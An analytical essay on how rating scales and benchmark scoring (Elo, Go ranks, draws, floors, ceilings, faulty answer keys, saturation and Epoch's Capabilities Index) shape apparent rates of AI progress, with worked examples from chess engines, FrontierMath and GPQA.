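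Some claims about acceleration hold on both the rating and strength scales. If a program's yearly rating gains are growing, its strength is accelerating too, and if its strength is growing by less each year, so is its rating. The scales disagree about whether a program is accelerating only when its strength gains are growing and its rating gains aren't. For example, a program that gains 400 Elo points in one decade, 300 in the next and 200 in the third is slowing down in rating, but its strength goes from 1 to 10, then 56, then 178, so it gains more strength each decade.

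Ord is mainly interested in runaway growth, and he finds that one version of that claim also holds for both strength and Elo. If strength went to infinity by some date, its logarithm would too, so Elo would reach infinity on the same date. A claim that growth is merely faster than exponential is less robust, because the logarithm of strength may not grow faster than exponentially. A program's expected score against a fixed opponent has an upper limit, so it would only approach 100% as the program's strength went to infinity.

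### How well the formula fits

Even the log-odds spacing is partly a choice. In an example from *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2021), A has an 80% chance of beating B, and B has an 80% chance of beating C. The Elo formula multiplies the two 4-to-1 odds and gives A a 94.1% chance of beating C. Arpad Elo originally suggested using the normal curve, which gives 95.4%. The two curves nearly agree for small rating gaps but differ at the extremes. An expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a lead of 1,200 points under the Elo formula and about 880 under the normal curve.

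Chess results can help decide between the formulas, because weaker players win more often than the normal curve predicts. But a program far above every human almost never loses to one, so its lead over them has to be estimated by adding up smaller gaps along a chain of other players. The total depends on the formula being right for each gap.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and people's votes between chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. In most cases, they estimated ratings from some of the games and fitted the model afresh to the rest. If the model were true, adding the earlier ratings should not have improved the new fit beyond chance. They used a variant of this test for the chatbots.

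A test on millions of games can detect tiny departures from a formula, but it doesn't measure how uneven the ratings are. Elo and its close relatives also predicted results better than more complex systems in six of the eight datasets, partly because most players had too few games for a complex system to learn from. Elo's formula ignores who moves first, but the effect is modest. White scores about 54 to 56% in chess, according to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025). That advantage is worth 28 to 42 points.

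A bigger problem is that some games have cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that ratings then depend on who plays whom. A program that has played mostly other programs could therefore have a different rating from the one it would earn against humans, which would change the date when it appears to pass the human champion. A match against the champion avoids this problem.

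### Luck and match length

A rating gap reflects a difference in skill relative to the luck in the results. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all games and skill decides the rest. A player who would score 91% on skill alone then scores 70%, and their 400-point lead shrinks to 151. Even a player who wins every game decided by skill scores only 75%, a lead of 191 points.

The odds no longer multiply either. If A has that maximum lead over B, and B has it over C, the Elo formula predicts that A will score 90% against C, but A scores 75% again. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that in some games where the odds don't combine as the formula requires, Elo can even misorder players who have a clear order.

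Longer contests have the opposite effect, because luck averages out. A tennis player with a 55% chance of winning each set has a 57.5% chance of winning a best-of-three match and a 59.3% chance of winning a best-of-five. In rating points, the player's lead is 35 for single sets, 52 for best-of-three and 65 for best-of-five, although their skill is the same in all three formats. Labelle calculates that best-of-three multiplies small rating gaps by 3/2 and best-of-five by 15/8.

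So comparing the width of the human range across games by counting rating points makes little sense. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football. We can't tell from results alone whether a given skill gap produces more reliable wins in tennis or the best tennis players differ more in skill. This matters less within a single game, since stretching every gap by the same factor doesn't change what share of the human range an AI has covered. It matters a lot if the factor varies along the scale, and Go players have measured a case where it does.

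### Go ranks against winning odds

Go has its own scale of skill, which is older than Elo's. Beginners start around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan, beyond which professionals have separate grades. One rank is roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before the game. A 1 dan who gets two stones from a 3 dan should win about half the time. A gap in rank therefore measures the head start that makes a game fair, whereas a gap in Elo measures how often the stronger player wins without one.

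The European Go Federation's rating scale sets ranks 100 points apart, with 1 dan at 2100. Unlike an Elo gap, a 100-point gap on this scale predicts different results at different levels. Under the formula used until 2021, which the European Go Database documents, a 20 kyu had a 38% chance of beating someone one rank stronger, equivalent to a gap of 87 Elo points. A 6 dan had a 21% chance, equivalent to 232 Elo points. According to the database, the chances differed because stronger players are more consistent.

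The current formula, as the software library skillratings implements it, sets A's odds against B at

((3300 − r_B)/(3300 − r_A))^7,

where r is the federation's rating. In Elo points, A's lead is 1,216 times the natural logarithm of the fraction in brackets. The table applies this to single ranks.

| One rank up | Weaker player's chance of beating the stronger | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
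| 30 kyu to 29 kyu | 46% | 29 |
| 20 kyu to 19 kyu | 44% | 39 |
| 10 kyu to 9 kyu | 42% | 57 |
| 1 kyu to 1 dan | 36% | 97 |
| 6 dan to 7 dan | 25% | 187 |

A Go program that climbs one rank a year from 30 kyu reaches 1 dan after 30 years and 7 dan after 36. Its progress is steady in handicap stones, but its yearly gain in Elo grows more than sixfold. A program that started at the same rank and gained 66 Elo points every year would also take 36 years to reach 7 dan, but it would reach 1 dan after 23 years and spend the other 13 on the last six ranks. It would gain more than two ranks in its first year and a third of a rank in its last.

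AI Impacts noted that the top Go ranks seem closer together than the lower ones. They are closer in handicap stones, since the federation's scale puts only 2.4 amateur ranks between the lowest and highest professional grades. But under the formula, those 2.4 ranks span about 620 Elo points, as many as the first thirteen ranks above 20 kyu combined.

DeepMind's AlphaGo shows how far the two scales can diverge. In October 2017 a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May, which implies a lead of about 363 Elo points. Dave de Vos, whose analysis led to the federation's new formula, converted DeepMind's ratings to Go ranks in the forum thread *Revised European go ratings* and put the two versions at the equivalent of 18 and 20 professional dan. At the federation's 30 points per professional grade, that two-grade gap is about 0.6 of a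 handicap stone. A 20 kyu player who gained the same 363 Elo points would go up more than eight ranks.

An AI approaching perfect play would level off in rank but keep climbing in Elo. The current formula makes winning odds infinite at a rating of 3300, or 13 dan, so each halving of the remaining distance to that rating adds another 843 Elo points. Labelle puts perfect play at about the same level, based on players' estimates that a perfect player would be three stones better than the top professionals.

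The number of Elo points a stone is worth is uncertain. Labelle collected estimates from about 50 to about 300, at various levels of play, and considers the American Go Association's constant 270 clearly too high for weak players. Errors in players' ratings also make the measured value of a stone too low. But in both the European data and Labelle's own fit, a stone raises the odds of winning by more at higher levels. Chess has a similar pattern. On Labelle's curve, fitted to handicap games, a pawn is worth about 70 Elo points between players rated 1000, 230 at 2200 and 410 at 2800.

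The strength that a rank represents can also change over time. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) found evidence that someone who was 2 dan in 2000 would have become 1 dan by 2020 without getting any weaker. The federation then recalculated past results. According to an email from its secretary in the thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, one 1 kyu player's rating rose from 1992 to 2068 in April 2021 as a result, which allowed the player to enter tournaments as a 1 dan. One rank at that level is about 100 Elo points, or two and a half years of progress for a program that gains 40 points a year. A timeline that uses "1 dan" as a reference point could be wrong by that much if nobody checks which year's 1 dan it refers to.

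### The ceiling in drawn games

Elo ratings have no upper limit, but in games that allow draws they can stop registering improvement. If a share d of the games are draws, the stronger player can score at most 1 − d/2. With 90% draws, the maximum score is 55%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 35 points. With 95% draws, the maximum lead is 17 points. In noughts and crosses, two careful children draw every time, so this ceiling lies within the human range. In chess, it mostly affects computer programs, because two programs that rarely make serious mistakes seldom beat each other.

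Pohl, in *UHO 2022 Openings released*, shows how strongly draws compress the gap between two engines. He matched Stockfish 14.1 against KomodoDragon 2.6 using different sets of openings, with 1,000 games per set. Some were ordinary balanced openings, and others were openings that strong humans had played but that left White with a clear advantage.

The table gives the average for four balanced sets and separate results for two unbalanced ones, which are labelled by White's advantage in pawns as evaluated by KomodoDragon. The first three columns of results are Pohl's. The last two show Stockfish's lead in other ways, calculated from his counts of wins, draws and losses.

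| Openings | Stockfish's score | Draws | Lead in Elo | Lead in Elo if draws don't count | Normalized Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 53.7% | 90% | 26 | 359 | 86 |
| White ahead by 1.1 to 1.2 | 63.4% | 54% | 96 | 232 | 149 |
| White ahead by 1.5 to 1.6 | 59.1% | 27% | 65 | 89 | 76 |

From balanced openings, Stockfish won 340 games, lost 43 and drew 3,617. Its ordinary Elo lead is 26 points, because it scored slightly more than half when draws count as half a point. If draws are ignored, the lead is 359 points, because it won about eight times as often as it lost. Unbalanced openings increase the ordinary Elo lead to 96 points by giving one engine an advantage to convert and the other a worse position to defend. If White's advantage is too big, the lead shrinks again, because each engine wins with White and loses with Black.

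Normalized Elo, a measure that the mathematician Michel Van den Bergh devised for engine testing, divides the lead by the typical variation in results:

N = (800/ln 10) × (s − ½)/σ,

where s is the average score and σ is the standard deviation of single-game results. The constant makes N match ordinary Elo for nearly equal players who never draw. Many draws make σ small, so a narrow but reliable lead counts for more. N also determines how many games testers need to tell two engines apart. To put Stockfish two standard errors ahead takes about 65 games from the balanced openings and 22 from the milder unbalanced ones.

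The figures in the table treat every game as independent, but in practice testers have the engines play each opening twice with colours switched and count the pair as one result. This removes much of the variation due to White's advantage, so counting pairs would probably raise the two lower figures. Normalized Elo therefore reduces the effect of draws but still depends on the openings. It also measures how easy a difference is to detect, which is not quite the same as how large it is.

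Unbalanced openings may not test the same skill as normal ones. In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl recalls that he turned to moves from human games because many chess fans dismissed his earlier, artificially constructed openings as not "real chess". Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Komodo engine, liked the new set but asked for milder versions. He saw a trade-off between spreading out the ratings and keeping positions that represent serious human chess. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the deeper objection that neither engine would have given the other such an advantage from the normal starting position, so the tests measure how well engines convert or survive positions they would never have allowed.

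That seems close enough to ordinary chess skill to show which engine is better, and Stockfish came out ahead in every Pohl test. But it does not preserve the size of the rating gaps between engines. If a rating list had switched from balanced to unbalanced openings, its engines would have appeared to improve three or four times faster afterward.

Current rating lists need the same caution. *VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, 2026) rates the June 2023 version of Stockfish at 3811 and the September 2026 version at 3905, a gain of 94 points. The games started from unbalanced openings, and Black won 41 of the 39,000. With balanced openings, the gain would be about 27 points if the ratio in the 2022 test still holds. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human rating exists for engines this strong.

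The rating software also affects the gaps between engines. On another engine list, with balanced openings and about 75% draws, the top two engines were only 14 points apart. A commenter in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* noted that the program used for that list also puts the top engines' ratings closer together than the one Pohl uses. Comparing engine progress above the human range with progress inside it therefore requires checking that the openings and the software stayed the same.

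### Winning odds and amounts of skill

Ratings are still the best of the usual scales for timing when a program overtakes human players in a contest. They separate the top players, whose percentiles bunch together, and differences in rating translate into odds of winning, whereas most raw scores have no such stated meaning. Being good at a game is also nearly the same as being likely to win it, so ratings miss little ability. Someone who wants to know when a program will beat the champion is already asking about the odds of winning.

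Even in chess, the odds of winning are an imperfect measure of how much better one player is. The best engines never lose to a human, so their measured odds have no upper limit, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Engines find moves that humans miss, but according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, it matters more that they avoid the clear mistakes that lose high-level games. A modest advantage in accuracy can therefore produce total dominance. Handicap stones in Go measure the size of an advantage instead of how reliably it wins, and by that measure the gap between engines and humans looks much smaller.

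The objection is stronger for work that has no opponent. A lawyer in court or a trader in a market has to beat someone, so the odds of winning are close to what a client pays for. A programmer mostly has to produce software that works. If one model beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it may be far less than a thousand times better at coding.

The Codeforces results leave the same question open. o3's rating was 1,051 points above o1's, so if those ratings follow the Elo formula, o3 would beat o1 in about 424 contests for each one it lost. It could do that by solving the same problems slightly faster each time, or by solving problems that o1 never could. The rating gap would be the same, but anyone paying for software would value the two improvements very differently. Item response models, which treat test questions as opponents, don't settle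 this because they measure the odds of answering questions correctly, not the value of the work.

The same source gives an example from hiring. Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, and they apply for the same jobs. Employers who can detect a 1% difference in productivity nearly always choose Alice, while those who can't detect differences smaller than 50% choose her only slightly more often than Bob. A rating based on job offers would put Alice far ahead in the first case and slightly ahead in the second, although the difference in productivity is the same.

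## Reading a raw score: floors, ceilings and the mix of questions

Most AI tests have no opponent. A model answers a fixed set of questions, and its raw score is the share it gets right. The simplest item response model treats each question as an opponent whose strength never changes. If θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

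This is Elo's formula in different units. The gap θ − b is the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds), and one unit equals about 174 Elo points.

### Why steady improvement makes an S

On a test where every question is equally hard, a model that starts one unit of ability below the questions' difficulty and gains one unit a year would score 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years. Its score rises 23 points in each of the first two years, then 15, then 7. In the three years before that, it would have scored 2%, 5% and 12%.

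The full curve is an S because the score, P, rises at a rate of P(1 − P) per unit of ability, which is 25 points per unit when the score is 50%, 9 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. Steady progress in ability therefore produces a surge in the middle of such a test and a slowdown near the top. There is no special reason to treat log-odds as the true scale of skill, but a score plotted against any scale without a top or bottom has to bend somewhere to stay between 0 and 100%.

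### The mix of questions

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the raw score is an average of many S-curves, and the shape of that average depends on the mix of difficulties. The table follows one model, still gaining one unit a year, on three invented tests. All questions on the uniform test have the same difficulty. The spread test has questions at every level from five units easier than the uniform test's to five units harder. Half the questions on the split test are four units easier than the uniform test's, and the other half are four units harder.

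| Year | Uniform test | Spread test | Split test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 25% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% | 37% |
| 3 | 12% | 30% | 44% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 73% | 60% | 52% |
| 7 | 88% | 70% | 56% |
| 8 | 95% | 79% | 63% |
| 9 | 98% | 87% | 75% |

On the uniform test, the model seems to improve suddenly around year 5. On the spread test, its score rises steadily by eight to ten points a year, and on the split test, its score seems to stall for several years and then start rising again. Going from 20% to 80% takes 2.8 years on the uniform test and 6.3 on the spread test.

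A human expert as able as the model in year 7 would score 88%, 70% and 56% on these tests, so the model matches the expert in year 7 on all three. But the flat stretch of the split test makes dates hard to estimate. With 100 questions, chance makes the date at which the model reached its year-5 ability uncertain by about ten weeks on the uniform test and nine months on the split test.

#### FrontierMath's tiers

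FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes three tiers, at roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level. In November 2024, the tiers made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the problems, and by February 2025 they made up 20%, 40% and 40%. An imaginary model that solves 60% of the undergraduate tier, 30% of the graduate tier and 10% of the research tier would score 32.5% on the November mix and 28% on the February mix.

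Epoch AI also picked 23 problems for a competition at MIT, 70% of them from the research tier. The imaginary model would score 21% on that mix. About forty strong students and specialists competed in eight teams, with four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams between them solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%.

Epoch AI reweighted the results by tier to estimate how people would do on the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same reweighting gave o4-mini about 37%, although it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The lower tiers carry 60% of the weight in the full benchmark, and only seven of the competition's problems came from them. Epoch AI suspects those seven were easier than usual for their tiers.

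When AI passed the average team therefore depends on which comparison one trusts. On the same 23 problems, o4-mini was already slightly ahead. No model had reached the reweighted 30% by October 2025, when the best single run on the full benchmark scored 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The comparison on shared problems seems safer, although o4-mini's lead of 22% to 19% amounts to less than one problem.

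### Floors

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Item response models allow for this with extra terms. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the version

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where c is the floor, d is the ceiling and a is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises.

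If the uniform test had four options per question, the model in the table would score 26%, 29% and 34% in its first three years. On 100 questions, a score in that range can easily be four or five points off by luck, so two years of steady progress might not show. The usual correction for guessing is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the raw score and c is the score expected from guessing. Here c is 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. The correction removes the bend that guessing causes but not the noise. Land and Bikel note that the floor can also be lower than chance if models favor a tempting wrong option.

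FrontierMath's answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing scores about zero, but zero is also a floor. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a harder test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. In the first official runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. A model with a 4% chance of solving each problem would solve none of the 68 about one time in sixteen. The four models that scored zero may differ widely in ability, but the test cannot rank them.

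A score can rise abruptly from the floor. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Those solutions did not have to stay within the benchmark's limit of $300 a problem, so they don't count towards any model's score.

### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

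Some questions no longer show progress because every model gets them right. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. On 8% of the questions, every general-purpose model gave the same answer, which was usually the right one.

Other questions can't show progress because their official answers are wrong. If a share w of the answer key is wrong, a perfect solver scores about 1 − w. With a tenth of the key wrong, a model's score rises from 81% to about 89% when its true accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, and a further rise in true accuracy to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score.

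FrontierMath had many more errors than its makers thought. They first estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 Epoch AI assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals.

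Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Digital Applied, a consultancy, reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, a later set of especially hard problems, rose from about 35% before the correction to 72.5% after it.

The faulty answer key can explain most of that jump, but perhaps not all. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so only 62% of the old set had been sound. A model that solves 72.5% of sound problems should have scored about 45% on the old set, ten points more than GPT-5.5 did. With so few problems, the difference could come from luck or from a change in how testers ran the model.

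The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of what AI could do. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 repeatedly on Tiers 1 to 3. It solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Together, all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved 57%. Epoch AI guessed that rerunning those models indefinitely would solve less than 70%, and that about 20% of the problems were sound but too hard for them.

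The later audit found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only about 57% had been sound. The match with the 57% that models had solved is partly coincidence, because some faulty problems were surely solvable as scored, for instance when a model made the same mistake as the problem's author, and some sound ones were too hard. But faulty problems probably account for much of what looked like the models' limit. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the uncorrected Tiers 1 to 3. If all its successes came from sound problems, it had solved nearly nine in ten of those.

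### Is it the AI or the test that has stopped?

A flat line of scores can mean that AI has stopped improving or that the test has stopped registering it. Bunched scores are the first warning. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

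S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

SE is the standard error of the gap, and S approaches 1 as the top five scores get closer together. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. The share with a high S was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tended to have a lower S. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

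The index is sensitive to one odd choice. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, and the top five scores in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, run from 93.7% to 96.0%. That gives an index of 0.93. Counting all 198 questions would give 0.34, which is only moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full count on their 60 benchmarks, the order hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their headline finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

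Bunched scores do not prove that a test has reached its ceiling. If five models are stuck near 20%, Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, because a better model could still score much higher.

It therefore helps to look at the questions that the best models still miss. Stronger models should be right more often, so if they are wrong more often on a question, its answer key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel used this to automate the check. For each question, they fitted two curves relating accuracy to model strength, one with its ceiling fixed at 100% and the other at zero, and flagged the question if the second fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, against 3% of the rest.

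In one flagged answer key, the reply marked as better was about Japanese business etiquette and claimed that women are expected to lead meetings. In another problem, both options gave the angle as 37°, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps.

Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to judge most labels, drawing on the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could cause errors in both the detector and the check on it. Human experts also make mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its corrections of a widely used exam-style benchmark with another team's and found one disagreement, where an expert on the other team had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

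A score above the ceiling is also suspect. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to grade other models' answers, matched 78% of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel detected, while similar models matched 38%. Its training data may have included the answers, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

Some of the remaining errors are the model's own mistakes rather than errors in the answer key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", but also mentions an accidental trick question in a primary-school maths benchmark that GPT-5.5 Pro, like people, still regularly got wrong.

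The most direct check is to give the same models a harder test. OpenAI's announcement includes these scores:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 30.0% |

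Claude Fable 5.1 scored one point higher than Claude Fable 5 on GPQA, the same on Tier 4 and 31 points higher on Terminal-Bench Science. Someone who saw only the first two results would conclude that the new version was barely an improvement. In Terminal-Bench Science, models carry out scientific work on a computer, so some of the gain may be in skills that GPQA doesn't measure.

A harder test can also be too hard. GPT-6 Astra scores near the ceiling on Tier 4 and near the floor on the Erdős problems, so a modest improvement would barely change either score. Researchers can cover the range of difficulty between such tests by combining many tests into one index.

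### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give no credit for a partly right answer. If a task has L steps, each step succeeds with chance p, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of success is p^L. With ten steps, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from 35% to 90%. At 50% per step, the chance is about one in a thousand, so an AI can improve at the steps for years while its score on the task stays near zero.

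In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic to question reports of "emergent abilities", which are missing in small language models and appear suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. They argued that the suddenness might come from the scoring.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, the ability to get longer answers right seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When the same outputs were scored by how many symbols had to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the strict measure. The original tests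 had too few questions to tell a low success rate from zero.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. When they replaced the multiple-choice marks for Google's LaMDA models with a score based on the probability the model gave each option, the jumps disappeared.

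Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Networks that compress and rebuild pictures improved smoothly with size, but they seemed to gain the ability to rebuild pictures suddenly when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen threshold. They got a similar jump in recognising handwritten characters by requiring several right answers in a row.

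The image tests show that a scoring rule can create a jump without any sudden change in the model. Some reported jumps may still have other causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities.

Jason Wei, who led the work that defined these abilities, accepts that softer measures smooth out some of the jumps. But he argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict measure is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 is of little use to them. He also gives examples in which the jump remains under softer scoring. On a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, even the probability that models assigned to the right answer improved with a sharp kink.

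Wei adds that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict when the strict score will rise sharply, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Epoch AI's repeated runs on FrontierMath provide some evidence. Epoch AI calculates that if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it would need about 709 attempts for a 50% chance of getting all ten right at least once. Repeated attempts can therefore detect progress that a single run misses. In October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, while the best single run reached 29%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50%. This fits the idea that models first solve a problem occasionally and then reliably, but it is only one benchmark, and errors in its answer key lowered scores.

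The scoring rule can even change who is ahead. Imagine a person and an AI who each get 90% of steps right on ten-step tasks. The AI's errors fall at random, so it completes 35% of the tasks. The person gets every step right in nine tasks out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth, and so completes 90%. Partial credit for each step would give them equal scores, but exact match, which counts only fully correct tasks, would put the AI far behind. AI may therefore pass a human reference point years earlier under one rule than under the other.

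### Measuring progress near the top

When scores are high, people often switch from accuracy to a measure that magnifies differences near 100%. The table compares four measures on the same series. Log error is minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so it rises by one each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten.

| Accuracy | Error rate | Log error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.004 | −4.6 |
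| 10% | 90% | 0.05 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 6.9 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds a tenth as many percentage points as going from 90% to 99%, but both steps cut the error rate by a factor of ten, so they are equal in log error and nearly equal in log-odds.

Accuracy is a good measure for someone who wants to know how many more cases will go right. In a million cases, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% prevents 90,000 errors, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% prevents another 9,000. If each error costs $1,000, the first improvement saves $90 million and the second saves $9 million.

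The error rate is better for judging the errors that remain. The later step, from 99% to 99.9%, cuts their cost from $10 million to $1 million, and it may determine whether anyone can use the AI without checking its work. A hospital that tolerates one error in a thousand can't use the AI unsupervised until it reaches 99.9%. On a task with a hundred steps that must all be right, the same improvement raises the success rate from 37% to 90%. Where each remaining error does a lot of harm, this is a large improvement, and a graph of log error makes it visible.

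Log error barely changes when accuracy is low, rising by only 0.04 as accuracy goes from 1% to 10%. Log-odds are equally sensitive at both ends, so they suit a series that starts near zero and finishes near 100%. Multiple-choice scores should be corrected for guessing before they are converted.

Both logarithmic measures magnify faults in the test along with progress. On GPQA, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.31 units of log-odds. If 3% of the answer key were wrong and both models always missed those questions, GPT-6 Astra's true lead would be 0.89 units. On Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, or 97.6%. One more right answer would make both its log error and its log-odds infinite, so near the ceiling the number of errors is safer to report than either measure.

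## Using an index that joins many tests

Epoch AI joins dozens of easy and hard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The ECI is a kind of item response model, but it treats each whole test as if it were one question. It predicts the score of model m on test b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

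Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty and α_b is its discrimination. The link function, σ, turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which the Elo formula also uses. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty.

### How two tests become one scale

Two tests can share a scale if some models have taken both. For example, if model A scores 12% and model B scores 73% on an easy test with a discrimination of 1, their log-odds are −2 and 1, so B is three units above A. If B then scores 12% and model C scores 50% on a harder test with the same discrimination, C is two units above B. C is therefore five units above A, even though A and C have not taken the same test.

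If the harder test had a discrimination of 2, the same scores would put C only one unit above B. The discrimination has to be estimated from other models that took both tests. If two models are one unit apart on the easy test but their log-odds differ by two on the hard test, the hard test discriminates twice as sharply.

After dropping every model with three scores or fewer, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible model-test pairs. Real scores never fit together perfectly, so their program minimizes the squared errors in the predicted scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values. It starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all discriminations at 1, then adjusts them together.

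The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Epoch AI therefore assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. The other values can shift slightly whenever new results come in.

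The table gives some scores from Epoch AI's data on three maths tests. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a contest for strong American high-school students. The FrontierMath scores are for Tiers 1 to 3, from before the 2026 corrections.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| LLaMA-65B | 112 | 54% | | |
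| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 142 | | 78% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

Only five models in this data, including GPT-4, took both GSM8K and the mock contest. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the contest. These scores clearly show that the contest is harder, but they are poor evidence of how much harder because they are so close to the top of one scale and the bottom of the other. The index has to use other tests to estimate the difference in difficulty.

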